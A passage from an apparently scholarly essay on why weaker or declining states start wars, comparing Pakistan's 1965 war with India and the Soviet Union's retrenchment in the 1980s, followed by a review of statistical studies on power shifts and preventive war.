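| Tanks | 720 | 950 |
| Combat and other aircraft | 700 | 280 |

India kept six of its sixteen divisions on the Chinese border, so the forces facing each other were closer in size than the two armies as a whole. Pakistan also had more tanks than India, and many of them were better. It had joined the American alliance system in 1954 and had since received about 650 million dollars in military grants. This aid included Patton tanks, F-86 fighters and a few F-104s, which could fly at twice the speed of sound. In a parliamentary debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Demands for Grants* (1964), one member complained that Pakistan's and China's aircraft were twice as fast as India's.

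India's defeat by China in 1962 made this advantage look larger. In a month of fighting in the Himalayas, China routed the Indian army in the north-east and then withdrew on its own terms. Many Pakistani officers concluded that India could not fight. But SIPRI's history of Indian arms policy, *Defence policy and practice*, attributes the defeat to political miscalculation, poor intelligence and a neglected mountain frontier. India had bought most of its modern weapons in the 1950s with Pakistan in mind and hardly used its air force against China. The 1962 war was therefore a poor guide to how India would fight on the plains of Punjab.

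### India's five-year plan

India nearly doubled its defence budget after the defeat, from 4.73 billion rupees to 8.67 billion. Early in 1964 it announced a five-year defence plan, starting that April. The army was to grow from 550,000 men (Chadha 2015, *An Assessment of Organisational Change in the Indian Army*) to 825,000, with 21 divisions, about twice as many as before. The air force was to have 45 modernised squadrons. India also planned to make more of its own weapons and build up its border areas.

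Ayub protested to the American president, Lyndon Johnson, in July 1964. In the *Letter From President Ayub to President Johnson*, he argued that China had no plan to invade India and that American weapons for India endangered Pakistan. Washington had just offered India twice as much military aid as in earlier years, and India expected that level to continue for five years.

Indian and American officials replied that the plan was meant for China. Nehru, the Indian prime minister until his death in May 1964, had personally assured Ayub of this, and many of the new divisions were mountain divisions. The Americans also made India cut the plan's foreign-exchange costs by about a fifth. None of this could reassure Pakistan for long, because Kashmir is mountainous too and India could move the divisions there whenever its quarrel with China cooled. India could promise not to do so, but Pakistan had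 no guarantee that it would keep its promise, which is an example of the commitment problem.

By August 1965 Pakistan had already lost part of its opportunity to attack before India's military buildup took effect. India's defence minister, Y. B. Chavan, had told parliament in March 1964 that the army had recruited nearly 300,000 men in a year, and according to Paul's figures India reached its manpower target before the war began. Its equipment was arriving more slowly. SIPRI finds that India did little to improve its tank force between the two wars, and the 225 Soviet T-55 tanks it ordered arrived only between 1968 and 1971. Factories for Soviet MiG-21 fighters were still in the early stages of construction in 1964. Pakistan's remaining advantage was in weapons and training, and it might have lasted a few more years.

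### Kashmir's special status

Pakistan's leaders also thought they were running out of time politically. India's constitution gave Kashmir more autonomy than any other state, which helped Pakistan argue that Kashmir's future was still undecided. In December 1964 India extended to Kashmir the articles that allowed the central government to dismiss a state government and rule directly. In the spring of 1965 Kashmir's prime minister took the title of chief minister, as in other states, and a governor appointed by Delhi replaced its elected head of state.

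A year earlier, Nehru had released Sheikh Abdullah, Kashmir's most popular politician, and let him travel to Pakistan to explore a settlement, but Nehru died during the visit. His successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, welcomed a conciliatory message from Ayub in his first broadcast and asked for patience (Pandalai, 2015, *Recounting 1965*). Shastri had to hold together a divided party and had little room to make concessions. India arrested Abdullah again in May 1965.

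Pakistan had reason to act soon, because a stronger Indian army would make Kashmir harder to take, and Kashmir's fuller integration into India would make foreign governments less likely to treat an attack as part of an unsettled dispute. Kashmiris also seemed ready to rebel. When a holy relic disappeared from a shrine near Srinagar in December 1963, huge crowds protested, and Pakistani leaders took this as a sign that Kashmiris wanted to join Pakistan.

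### Bhutto's argument and the Rann of Kutch

Bhutto was the main advocate of acting soon. On 1 March 1965 he wrote to the philosopher Bertrand Russell that the Western powers and the Soviet Union were competing to turn India into "a mighty arsenal", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 65070*. In May he told Ayub that Western aid was quickly shifting the balance in India's favour and that a bold stand now would improve the chances of a negotiated settlement. According to a Daily Times review (2018) of Farooq Bajwa's history of the war, Bhutto convinced Ayub that Indian defences would soon become impregnable.

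In April 1965 India and Pakistan fought a small war over the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on the border near the Arabian Sea. The Pakistanis, using Patton tanks, did better in the fighting, which seemed to prove him right. Britain arranged a ceasefire at the end of June, and both sides agreed to arbitration, which later gave Pakistan about a tenth of the area it claimed.

Ayub concluded that India would back down under pressure. In a passage quoted in Brown Pundits' *Operation Grand Slam (1965 War)*, he wrote that "Hindu morale" would give way after one or two well-timed blows. But India had reasons to hold back in the Rann that did not apply elsewhere, since the marsh was easier to reach from the Pakistani side and would soon flood. Phadke (2015), in *Air Power in the 1965 Indo-Pakistan War*, adds that India was still expanding its military and did not want a larger war. Shastri told parliament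 in April that if Pakistan persisted, the army would choose its own strategy. India also massed troops on the Punjab border.

### From infiltration to war

Ayub ordered Bhutto and the army's commander, General Musa, to revive the Kashmir question, weaken India's resolve and bring it to the negotiating table without provoking a general war, according to Medals and Ribbons (2025). In the first operation, Gibraltar, guerrillas trained for the purpose by Pakistan crossed the ceasefire line along eight routes, from Kargil in the north to Poonch in the south-west. Estimates of their number range from several thousand to 30,000. They were to blow up bridges, raid army posts and start an uprising in the Valley. Paul says the planners' fallback, if the revolt failed, was for the fighting to draw international attention and lead to serious talks.

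Few Kashmiris joined them, and many helped the Indian police and army instead, as Open's *1965 War* describes. Kashmiris had protested against Indian rule, but that did not mean they were willing to fight for Pakistan, and the planners had done little to prepare them. India then crossed the ceasefire line to block the infiltration routes. On 28 August it captured the Haji Pir Pass, a main route between the two parts of Kashmir.

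After losing ground, Pakistan launched Operation Grand Slam on 1 September. Infantry and tanks overran the Indian positions at Chhamb, in southern Kashmir, and headed for the bridge at Akhnur. Taking the bridge would have cut off the Indian troops to the west and threatened India's road to the Valley. On the second day the army replaced the operation's commander, Major General Akhtar Malik, with Major General Yahya Khan. The advance slowed while Yahya took over, and Indian reinforcements arrived. Pakistani officers still argue about whether Malik would have taken Akhnur.

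On 6 September Indian troops crossed the international border towards Lahore, Pakistan's second city, and two days later others attacked near Sialkot. Pakistan had to abandon Grand Slam to defend Punjab. Its armoured division counter-attacked at Khem Karan, but its Patton tanks got stuck in flooded fields, and India counted nearly a hundred tanks destroyed or captured. SIPRI reports that the Patton crews struggled with the automatic fire controls and that Pakistani pilots found the F-104 hard to handle. Near Sialkot, Pakistani forces stopped India's tanks at Chawinda.

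### Why the war did not stay in Kashmir

Pakistan's plan depended on India fighting only in Kashmir. Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, explains that Bhutto thought fighting was permissible in Kashmir because it was disputed territory, but that an Indian attack across the international border would be illegal and bring condemnation. India had also fought only in Kashmir in 1947 and 1948.

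There were good reasons to doubt this. In a message his ambassador passed on in May 1965, Ayub complained that India had concentrated almost all its striking power on Pakistan's borders, and warned that a war between the two countries would have no frontiers (*Letter From the Ambassador of Pakistan (Ahmed) to Secretary of State Rusk*). Musa said the army expected a counter-offensive in Punjab, according to Indian Defence Review. Pakistan was nevertheless unready when it came, with a quarter of its army on leave, according to the Daily Times' *Ayub and the 1965 war*.

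The success of Operation Grand Slam made an Indian attack on Pakistani Punjab more likely. India was weak around Akhnur and stronger near Lahore, so the better Pakistan did in Kashmir, the more India stood to gain by fighting elsewhere. A limited-aims strategy works only if the stronger state would accept a loss rather than widen the war, or if someone else holds it back. India regarded Kashmir as its own territory, and Shastri could hardly accept another defeat three years after losing to China.

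The assumption that fighting would stay in Kashmir probably mattered more to the decision than any forecast about weapons. In Powell's model, the less a war destroys, the smaller the expected decline that can justify it. A raid and a short campaign in Kashmir would destroy little, so even a modest Indian gain in strength could justify them. An Indian invasion of Punjab, where Pakistan had its richest farmland and much of its army, would be far more destructive, and only a much larger expected decline could justify risking it.

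Ayub was counting on foreign governments to restrain India, and Britain's mediation in the Rann of Kutch had encouraged him. Chaudhuri (2019), in *'Just Another Border Incident'*, thinks this may have been the most important of the assumptions that failed. The CIA's intelligence estimate of 24 March 1965, *The Prospects for Pakistan*, judged that Ayub probably expected American aid to continue because the United States had so many interests in his country. It also predicted that India and Pakistan would avoid major hostilities.

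The American ambassador had warned Pakistan against using American weapons in a conflict with India, according to *Remembering the 1965 War* (2024). When the war began, the United States stopped supplying arms to both sides. This hurt Pakistan much more, because most of its modern equipment was American and it had ammunition for only about two weeks. In mid-September, China threatened India over a border dispute, but American intelligence thought a Chinese attack unlikely, and Ayub did not want to depend on one.

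### How much did the arms balance matter?

Writers disagree about why Ayub took the risk. Outlook India describes Gibraltar as an attempt to grab the Valley before India achieved military dominance. Chaudhuri lists four assumptions behind the strategy, one of which was that India's arms imports would make conventional war pointless by the end of the 1960s. But he thinks the Rann clash was central to Ayub and Bhutto's decision. SIPRI attributes the attack to Pakistan's success in the Rann and India's political weakness after Nehru's death, and does not mention a fear of Indian rearmament.

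Ayub may also have had domestic political motives. He had won a rigged presidential election in January 1965 against Fatima Jinnah, sister of Pakistan's founder. The Express Tribune reports the view that he wanted a spectacular success to secure his place in history, but cautions that no authoritative account of his reasons exists. Much of the inside evidence comes from his information secretary and biographer, Altaf Gauhar, who blamed Bhutto and the foreign ministry for Gibraltar. Gauhar had reason to protect Ayub, and Ayub's own remark about Indian morale shows that he needed little persuading.

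The strongest evidence against a purely preventive motive is that Pakistan did not attack in 1962, when India's army was in disarray and had not yet begun its large expansion. If the arms balance had been decisive, that would have been the time to attack. Ayub held back, partly under American pressure, and critics at home called him weak. But he may have expected results from the Kashmir talks that the Americans and British arranged after the Chinese war, and he learned only later how large India's military expansion would be.

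Pakistan had wanted Kashmir since 1947, so the arms balance did not create that aim. But it helps explain why Ayub lost patience in 1965, when several other things also made an attack look promising. In Van Evera's terms, Pakistan faced a window of opportunity more than one of vulnerability. Ayub told Johnson that Pakistan's security was in danger, but the plan he approved was meant to win territory or bring about negotiations, and it exposed Pakistan to the Indian attack he said he feared.

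### The ceasefire and the later balance

The UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire, and both governments accepted one from 23 September. India held roughly 1,800 square kilometres of territory previously held by Pakistan, and Pakistan held about 550 previously held by India. Around 3,000 Indian and 3,800 Pakistani soldiers had died. Some Indians think their government stopped too early. IDSA's *The Context of the Cease-Fire Decision in the 1965 India-Pakistan War* describes the usual account, in which the army chief wrongly told Shastri that India could not sustain the fighting much longer.

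The Soviet Union brought Ayub and Shastri together at Tashkent, where they signed an agreement on 10 January 1966, hours before Shastri died. It required both armies to return to the positions they had held on 5 August 1965, so India gave back the Haji Pir Pass and Pakistan gave up Chhamb. The agreement did not settle the dispute over Kashmir. Many Pakistanis, whose government had told them they were winning, protested against the terms. Bhutto left the government and later led the opposition to Ayub, who resigned in 1969.

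India continued to rearm. Its defence budget for 1966–67 was a record, although Chadha's figures show defence spending falling from 3.4 to 3.1 percent of GDP that year. The U.S. State Department's 1966 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* valued the Soviet arms programme for India at more than $250 million, including three squadrons of MiG-21s. Pakistan lost its American military grants and turned to China for tanks and aircraft. Bhutto had been roughly right about the trend, but the war made it worse by cutting Pakistan off from the supplier of its best weapons.

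The war also weakened Pakistan from within. Only one division had been left to defend East Pakistan, more than 1,500 kilometres away across India. In February 1966 the Bengali leader Sheikh Mujibur Rahman demanded self-government for the east, including its own militia. The army's attempt to crush his movement in 1971 led to a revolt and another war with India. India captured about 90,000 Pakistani soldiers and civilians in the east, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

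## The Soviet Union in the 1980s, which fell behind and did not attack

Throughout the Cold War the Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, and from the 1970s its economy was also growing more slowly. Its leaders knew that, like Japan in 1941, it was both weaker and declining. Some of them feared an American nuclear attack, but they never started a war with the United States. After Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Communist Party in March 1985, they chose retrenchment, which means cutting commitments and forces to fit a state's resources. They signed arms treaties, withdrew from Afghanistan and gave up control of their allies in Eastern Europe.

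### The gap as Moscow saw it

Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew fast from the 1920s to the 1960s. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, show that growth slowed from 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57 percent of American output in 1970, though some of the agency's own economists thought that figure was far too high. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Vadim Medvedev, who sat on the party's ruling committee, the Politburo, recalled that its members worked on the assumption that industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and real incomes had fallen.

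Unlike Germany before 1914, the Soviet Union had little room to spend more on arms. In the early 1980s it was already spending 15 to 20 percent of its GDP on defence, at least four times the American share. It also spent about 2 percent on foreign aid and sent Eastern Europe energy and raw materials in return for goods that few other countries would have bought.

The gap was widest in computing. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8.7 million. Soviet officers trusted their existing weapons but worried about the next generation. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff until September 1984, gave the best-known warning in an interview with the army newspaper in May 1984. He said that accurate long-range weapons linked to automated reconnaissance would make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effect close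 to that of nuclear weapons. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov saying in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondering whether that was possible without a political one.

Ogarkov's deputy, General Makhmut Gareev, remembered planning a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the 1950s nuclear programme. But the Soviet economy grew fastest in the 1950s and had stalled by the 1980s. By Gorbachev's figures, the military already took 20 of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science.

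Western firms were also sharing research costs. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted about 6 new agreements between firms a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Nearly all these partnerships linked firms in North America, Western Europe and Japan, so Soviet engineers had to work alone. The KGB, the Soviet security service, stole much Western technology, but Vladimir Putin, then a KGB officer, recalled that its agents grew frustrated because Soviet industry could not absorb what they brought home.

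American nuclear plans also worried Moscow. The United States was developing two very accurate missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, and was about to station shorter-range missiles in Western Europe. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to build defences against ballistic missiles. According to Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, planners in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, feared a first strike in which the accurate missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons and the defences would stop the rest. Reagan thought SDI might take twenty years or more.

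### The war scare

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that they must "not miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". The National Security Archive (2018) notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended a first strike. His new programme, Operation RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), was to look for signs of one. Proposed signs included full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

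In July 1981 Andropov privately told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted military superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". Japan's planners had feared much the same in 1941 and chose war. After Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982, he told Vice President George Bush that he wanted cooperation and warned that the alternative could be catastrophic.

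Tension peaked in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Official Soviet media warned of war. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, Ogarkov openly compared the United States to Nazi Germany. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

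A 1990 report by a board that advised the American president on intelligence, as quoted by the National Security Archive, described Soviet concern about a surprise attack as "compelling the Soviets to consider a preemptive strike" at the first sign of American preparations. American agencies had reached varying conclusions at the time, according to an official editorial note published by the Archive.

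Miles, who used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records, thinks the scare is largely a myth. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and the KGB and its partners did not settle on the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Some Soviet air and missile units raised their readiness, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would be unlikely if Soviet officers had expected a real strike. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then Ogarkov's deputy, accused Gordievsky of inventing the story to impress the West.

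Much of this evidence comes from the recollections of officers who had reason to present themselves as calm, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Even so, Miles's case is stronger, because the timing of the alert and the Politburo's agenda do not depend on anyone's memory.

### Was a first strike ever an answer to decline?

The dispute about 1983 concerns a preemptive attack, and the records Miles uses don't show Soviet leaders considering a preventive one. *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002) searches for hard-line alternatives to retrenchment and finds only one, which Gareev and Ogarkov proposed in the Brezhnev years. Their proposal was also a form of retreat, since they wanted to abandon Third World clients, shrink the army, reduce the forces in Eastern Europe and focus on microelectronics instead.

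A Soviet planner could have seen a shrinking opportunity to attack, as Moltke had with the Schlieffen Plan. Before the MX missile entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that a perfectly timed Soviet attack could in theory destroy America's land-based missiles through most of the 1980s, after which the MX would threaten more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic payload. But the United States might have launched its missiles before the Soviet ones landed, and it kept roughly half of its strategic warheads on submarines that the Soviet navy could not reliably find.

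Soviet leaders had seen estimates of what a war with the United States would do to their country. In 1972 their staff briefed them on a hypothetical American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, then party leader, trembled when he was asked to push a button, and checked that it was only an exercise. This account comes from the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

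### Why falling behind did not lead to war

Nuclear weapons made an attack suicidal and also made decline less frightening. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought that if they waited a few years, they would be unable to defend themselves. The Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads as its growth slowed, so an invader would have risked its own cities even if Soviet tanks and computers were a generation out of date. Brooks and Wohlforth note that nuclear weapons gave a "margin of safety" that made the retrenchment easier for many to accept, though the weapons did not cause it.

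Neither superpower could win a nuclear war in any useful sense, so a weak economy hardly changed the Soviet Union's chances. In Powell's model, decline also could not come close to justifying a war that destroyed 85 percent of what was at stake.

Powell's other explanation for war, the endless cost of arming, fits Soviet finances better. But a state that is safe from conquest can avoid that cost by arming less.

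SDI was the one development that might have removed this safety, and Gorbachev's conduct suggests that he was at first unsure whether it would. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory, and the talks failed. Soviet scientists had been advising him that decoys and extra warheads would defeat such defences at a fraction of their cost. In February 1987 he stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed that December.

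Probably no attack would have closed the gap, either. Japan in 1941 could seize the oil it lacked, but the Soviet Union lacked a modern electronics industry, and the leading ones were in the United States and Japan. The Warsaw Pact had more tanks in Europe than NATO and might have overrun West Germany. But NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing, and even a successful invasion would have cut the captured factories off from their American and Japanese partners. The Soviet Union also had no deadline like Japan's, because it produced its own oil and could go on defending itself indefinitely.

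Gorbachev's ideas and the chance of a deal with Washington cannot explain why there was no attack before 1985. Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who ruled before Gorbachev, faced the same decline and did not share his ideas. Arms talks were going badly, and in November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In an interview that The Black Vault summarises, Akhromeev said there was never an imminent danger of war between 1970 and 1987. The two conditions that held throughout were secure arsenals on both sides and the lack of a useful target.

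The Soviet case cannot separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effect of having no target worth attacking, because the weapons were a large part of the reason no target was worth attacking. It does show that a great power can be weaker, declining, heavily armed and afraid of its rival without going to war with it. A better test of the arsenal's importance would be a declining nuclear power that could stop its decline with a small, quick attack, and the Soviet Union was never in that position.

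### Necessity or conviction

The Soviet Union could have held its position without attacking, and Gorbachev at first came close to doing so. His first five-year plan raised military spending, and he tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it. He hoped that faster growth would pay for both. In October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it". By 1988 the growth had not come, and the budget deficit had risen from 2.4 percent of GDP to 8.8 percent in two years. That December he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return.

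Brooks and Wohlforth explain Soviet retrenchment mainly by cost. Retrenchment offered a way to save money, weaken the coalition against the Soviet Union and gain Western technology, which Western governments restricted for political reasons. Their best evidence comes from men who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup against him in 1991, later said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose NATO's members. Igor Belousov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues that they needed a treaty on strategic arms "like we need bread and water".

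English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faults Brooks and Wohlforth for leaving out the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, who wanted good relations with the West for their own sake. He accepts that economic decline was necessary for reform but denies that it was enough. He also suspects that officers such as Yazov went along to protect their careers. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that they never called retrenchment inevitable, only the most likely response. Wohlforth argues elsewhere that realist theory, which explains policy by the distribution of power, predicts that a state in Moscow's position will appease the stronger superpower.

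The historian Mark Kramer points out that Politburo records from 1980 are already full of worry about Soviet relative power, yet the leaders of that time would not have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks Soviet leaders had known about the economic problem since the late 1960s and were already adjusting to it. His main evidence is Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. On 10 December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out even if Solidarity took power, partly because Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy. Poland's own government imposed martial law three days later, so we don't know whether Soviet leaders would have kept their troops out if Solidarity had taken power.

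Economic pressure therefore explains well why Soviet leaders of every kind wanted to spend less abroad, but it explains less well how far Gorbachev went. Gareev and Ogarkov had wanted a smaller empire so that the Soviet Union could compete again in military technology. Gorbachev let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 without using force, although Brooks and Wohlforth think he would have been happy to keep them. His own convictions probably mattered most at that point, because he had already begun to cut the army and a crackdown was still possible.

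Gorbachev had hoped that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both dissolve and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers. But once the balance had shifted, the West asked for more, as Fearon's model of the commitment problem predicts. NATO survived, and in 1990 Gorbachev accepted a united Germany as a member. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 under pressure from its own republics, with its nuclear arsenal intact.

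## What the cases share and how typical they are

Of the five states, only the Soviet Union did not go to war. The table compares all five on the same conditions. The rows on trust, outside help and waiting record what leaders believed at the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Japan, 1904 | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | Pakistan, 1965 | Soviet Union, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker at the outset? | Yes, but stronger in the Far East | Its alliance was; Germany alone was stronger than any one enemy | Yes, but briefly stronger in the Pacific | Yes, but with better tanks and aircraft | Yes, except in nuclear weapons |
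| Expected power shift and its date | Russian railway and battleships, within about a year | Russian army programme, 1917 | Oil gone within two years; fleet far behind by 1944 | Indian rearmament, by 1969 | Growing economic and technical lag, no fixed date |
| Trust in the rival's promises | Little | Little | None | Little | Little at first, more after 1985 |
| Plan for a short or limited war | Early victories, then peace talks | Defeat France in six weeks, then Russia | Seize the south in months, then outlast the Americans | Fight only in Kashmir | None |
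| Hope of allies or mediation | British alliance, American mediation | Austria-Hungary; some hope that Britain would stay out | A German victory; no mediator | Foreign pressure on India | None that would help |
| Was waiting tolerable? | No | Leaders disagreed | No | Yes for its security, no for its claim to Kashmir | Yes |
| Result | Won, close to exhaustion | Lost | Lost and occupied | Gained no territory | No war; retreat, then break-up |

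The governments in the table distrusted their rivals to nearly the same degree. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s trusted American promises little more than Japan's leaders had in 1941, so distrust alone cannot explain why Japan attacked and the Soviet Union did not. Unlike the four attackers, the Soviet Union did not expect its chances to collapse by a particular date and had no plan for a war that would leave it better off.

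Pakistan, like the Soviet Union, did not have to fight to stay secure, but its leaders thought their territorial claim was slipping away.

Germany was the strongest single power and planned to defeat both France and Russia outright, while the other three attackers expected a stronger enemy to settle without being defeated. Japan in 1904 was the only attacker that had both a treaty that kept other powers out and a prospective mediator, and the only one that won.

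Five cases cannot show which condition mattered most, because several conditions vary together. The Soviet Union, for example, lacked a deadline, a plan and outside help.

### Weaker attackers whose rivals were not pulling away

Paul's book on weaker attackers covers six wars. Three are in the table (Japan's two and Pakistan's). In the other three, China entered the Korean War against American-led forces in 1950, Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 to recover the Sinai Peninsula, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982.

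The chapter *Explaining war initiation by weaker powers in asymmetric conflicts* (Paul 1994) compares wars to forest fires. Many forests could burn at any time, but whether one does depends on things like temperature and wind. Similarly, states always lack an authority above them, so that lack cannot explain why a war starts in a particular year. Paul looks for more immediate causes that recur from war to war and proposes four: a plan that makes war look worthwhile, a short-term gain in offensive weapons, the support of a great power, and the kind of group that holds power at home.

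Paul's *Conclusion* (1994) rates each of these from 0 (absent) to 10 (very strong) for the six wars and for occasions when governments considered war but did not start one. He concludes that the plan, which in these wars was a limited-aims strategy, was of major importance. Such a plan makes most of the rival's strength irrelevant for a time, because the attacker needs only enough force to take and hold its objective. The ratings are Paul's own judgement, and he knew which episodes had ended in war when he assigned them.

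None of the three additional wars began with a clearly widening power gap, so a weaker state can attack without expecting to fall further behind. China came closest to a preventive war. Its leaders feared a lasting American presence on their border, but they were reacting to an army that was already advancing towards it. Egypt wanted to restart diplomacy over land it had lost in 1967, and new Soviet missiles had made it easier to cross the Suez Canal under air attack. Argentina would probably have done better to wait, because Britain was planning to cut its surface fleet and had agreed to sell an aircraft carrier, but Argentina's military rulers faced protests at home.

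All three also attacked states that had nuclear weapons. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states, five of them started by the non-nuclear side. He argues that these attackers relied partly on a taboo against using nuclear weapons and partly on having modest aims, since a nuclear state can give up a desert or some islands without facing decisive defeat. He also cites Geller's study of 393 international confrontations between 1946 and 1976, which found that nuclear weapons had no apparent effect on whether the non-nuclear side escalated a dispute with a nuclear state.

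Of Paul's six attackers, only Japan in 1904 won its war outright. China fought the Americans to a stalemate. Egypt was losing when the fighting stopped, although it recovered Sinai by treaty a few years later. The other three were defeated or gained nothing.

Weaker sides win more often than that in unequal wars generally. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) found that they won nearly 30 percent of such wars between 1800 and 1998, and that their share of victories grew over time. He measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and kept only wars in which the stronger side still had at least a five-to-one advantage.

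That rate is weak evidence of how often weaker attackers win, because Arreguín-Toft generally assumes that the strong side attacked. He explains many weak victories by guerrilla warfare, which can prolong a war until the stronger side gives up, but a weaker attacker usually needs a quick settlement before its rival can use its full resources. He also notes that Paul lists twenty wars started by weaker sides between 394 BC and 1993, eleven of which are among the roughly 195 wars in Arreguín-Toft's own study. On those figures, the weaker side started about 6 percent of very unequal wars.

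### The peaceful cases that are missing

Studies of famous wars have a selection bias, because scholars chose the cases knowing that war had broken out. Even if every weaker state that attacked had expected to fall further behind, many other states with the same expectation might have stayed at peace.

Suppose, for illustration, that weaker states started 12 wars over 1,200 years of rivalry, counting each pair of states separately, and that the gap was widening before 8 of them. If the gap was widening in 400 of those years, the risk of such a war was 2 percent a year with a widening gap and 0.5 percent without one. If it was widening in 800 of those years, the risk was 1 percent a year either way, so a widening gap made no difference. The wars are the same in both versions, so studying them alone can't show which version is true.

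Many states facing a rising rival did not start a war. Levy points out that Britain did not fight the United States when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons. Britain and France held back in 1936, when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in breach of its treaties. One explanation is that British and French leaders feared a preventive war would look illegitimate at home and abroad, and would leave an unstable peace even if they won. Most of these states were stronger than their rivals, so they had better odds than the attackers in the table.

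The written record probably adds to the bias. Ministers who decide on war leave papers in which they argue that the time is right, and historians study them for decades. A government that briefly worried about decline and then did nothing leaves fewer such papers, and fewer people read them.

### Do power shifts make war more likely?

One remedy is to compare wars with the peaceful periods around them, as A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler did for the strongest states in *The War Ledger* (1980). They examined twenty cases from the 1860s onwards, each a pair of leading powers over about twenty years. In ten cases the two states were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other. Five of these led to war, and none of the other ten cases did.

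In Organski and Kugler's theory, a rising challenger starts the war because the existing order denies it the status and rewards it wants. A challenger that attacked before catching up would be the weaker side, but it would be gaining power. Copeland objects that a rising state has no good reason to attack early, because it could get what it wants more easily by waiting. He also quotes Organski and Kugler's finding that when the world wars began, Germany had already overtaken Britain, but its coalition had not yet overtaken the opposing one. Their evidence therefore supports a link between shifting power and war better than it supports their account of who attacks and why.

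Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, ran the first general statistical test of the preventive motive. He defined the motive in measurable terms, counted how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present, but it had no consistent effect.

Bell and Johnson (2015) reached a different result in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. They argued that the theory concerns what leaders expect, while earlier tests had mostly used past changes in power. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely another state was to start one against it.

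Levy offers a reason why broad measures of power might miss the preventive motive. Standard indices combine quantities such as troops, steel and population, which change gradually, but governments often fear a sudden change, such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway or the 1955 Czech arms sale to Egypt that helped bring on Israel's attack the following year. Such an index would also have missed Japan's expected oil shortage in 1941.

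Bell and Johnson's forecasts are closer to the theory, but they are calculated from the available figures, and leaders may believe something else. Van Evera thinks governments often imagine that a window of opportunity is closing. If he is right, forecasts would miss some of the fears that lead to war. Bell and Johnson's result also covers attackers of every strength. It supports the claim that an expected power shift raises the risk of war, but it does not show how much such a shift raises the risk that a weaker state will attack.

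### How declining great powers usually behave

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) selected cases of great-power decline regardless of what followed. They counted a power as declining if it lost its place in the ranking of national economies and did not regain it for at least five years, and found eighteen cases since 1870. A Belfer Center summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that the declining power retrenched in eleven to fifteen of these cases and that war broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four.

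Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years they cut their military personnel by an average of 0.8 percent, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1 percent. Powers in steep decline signed twice as many alliance agreements as the average great power. Retrenchment also worked fairly often, since six of the fifteen states that tried it later regained their former rank.

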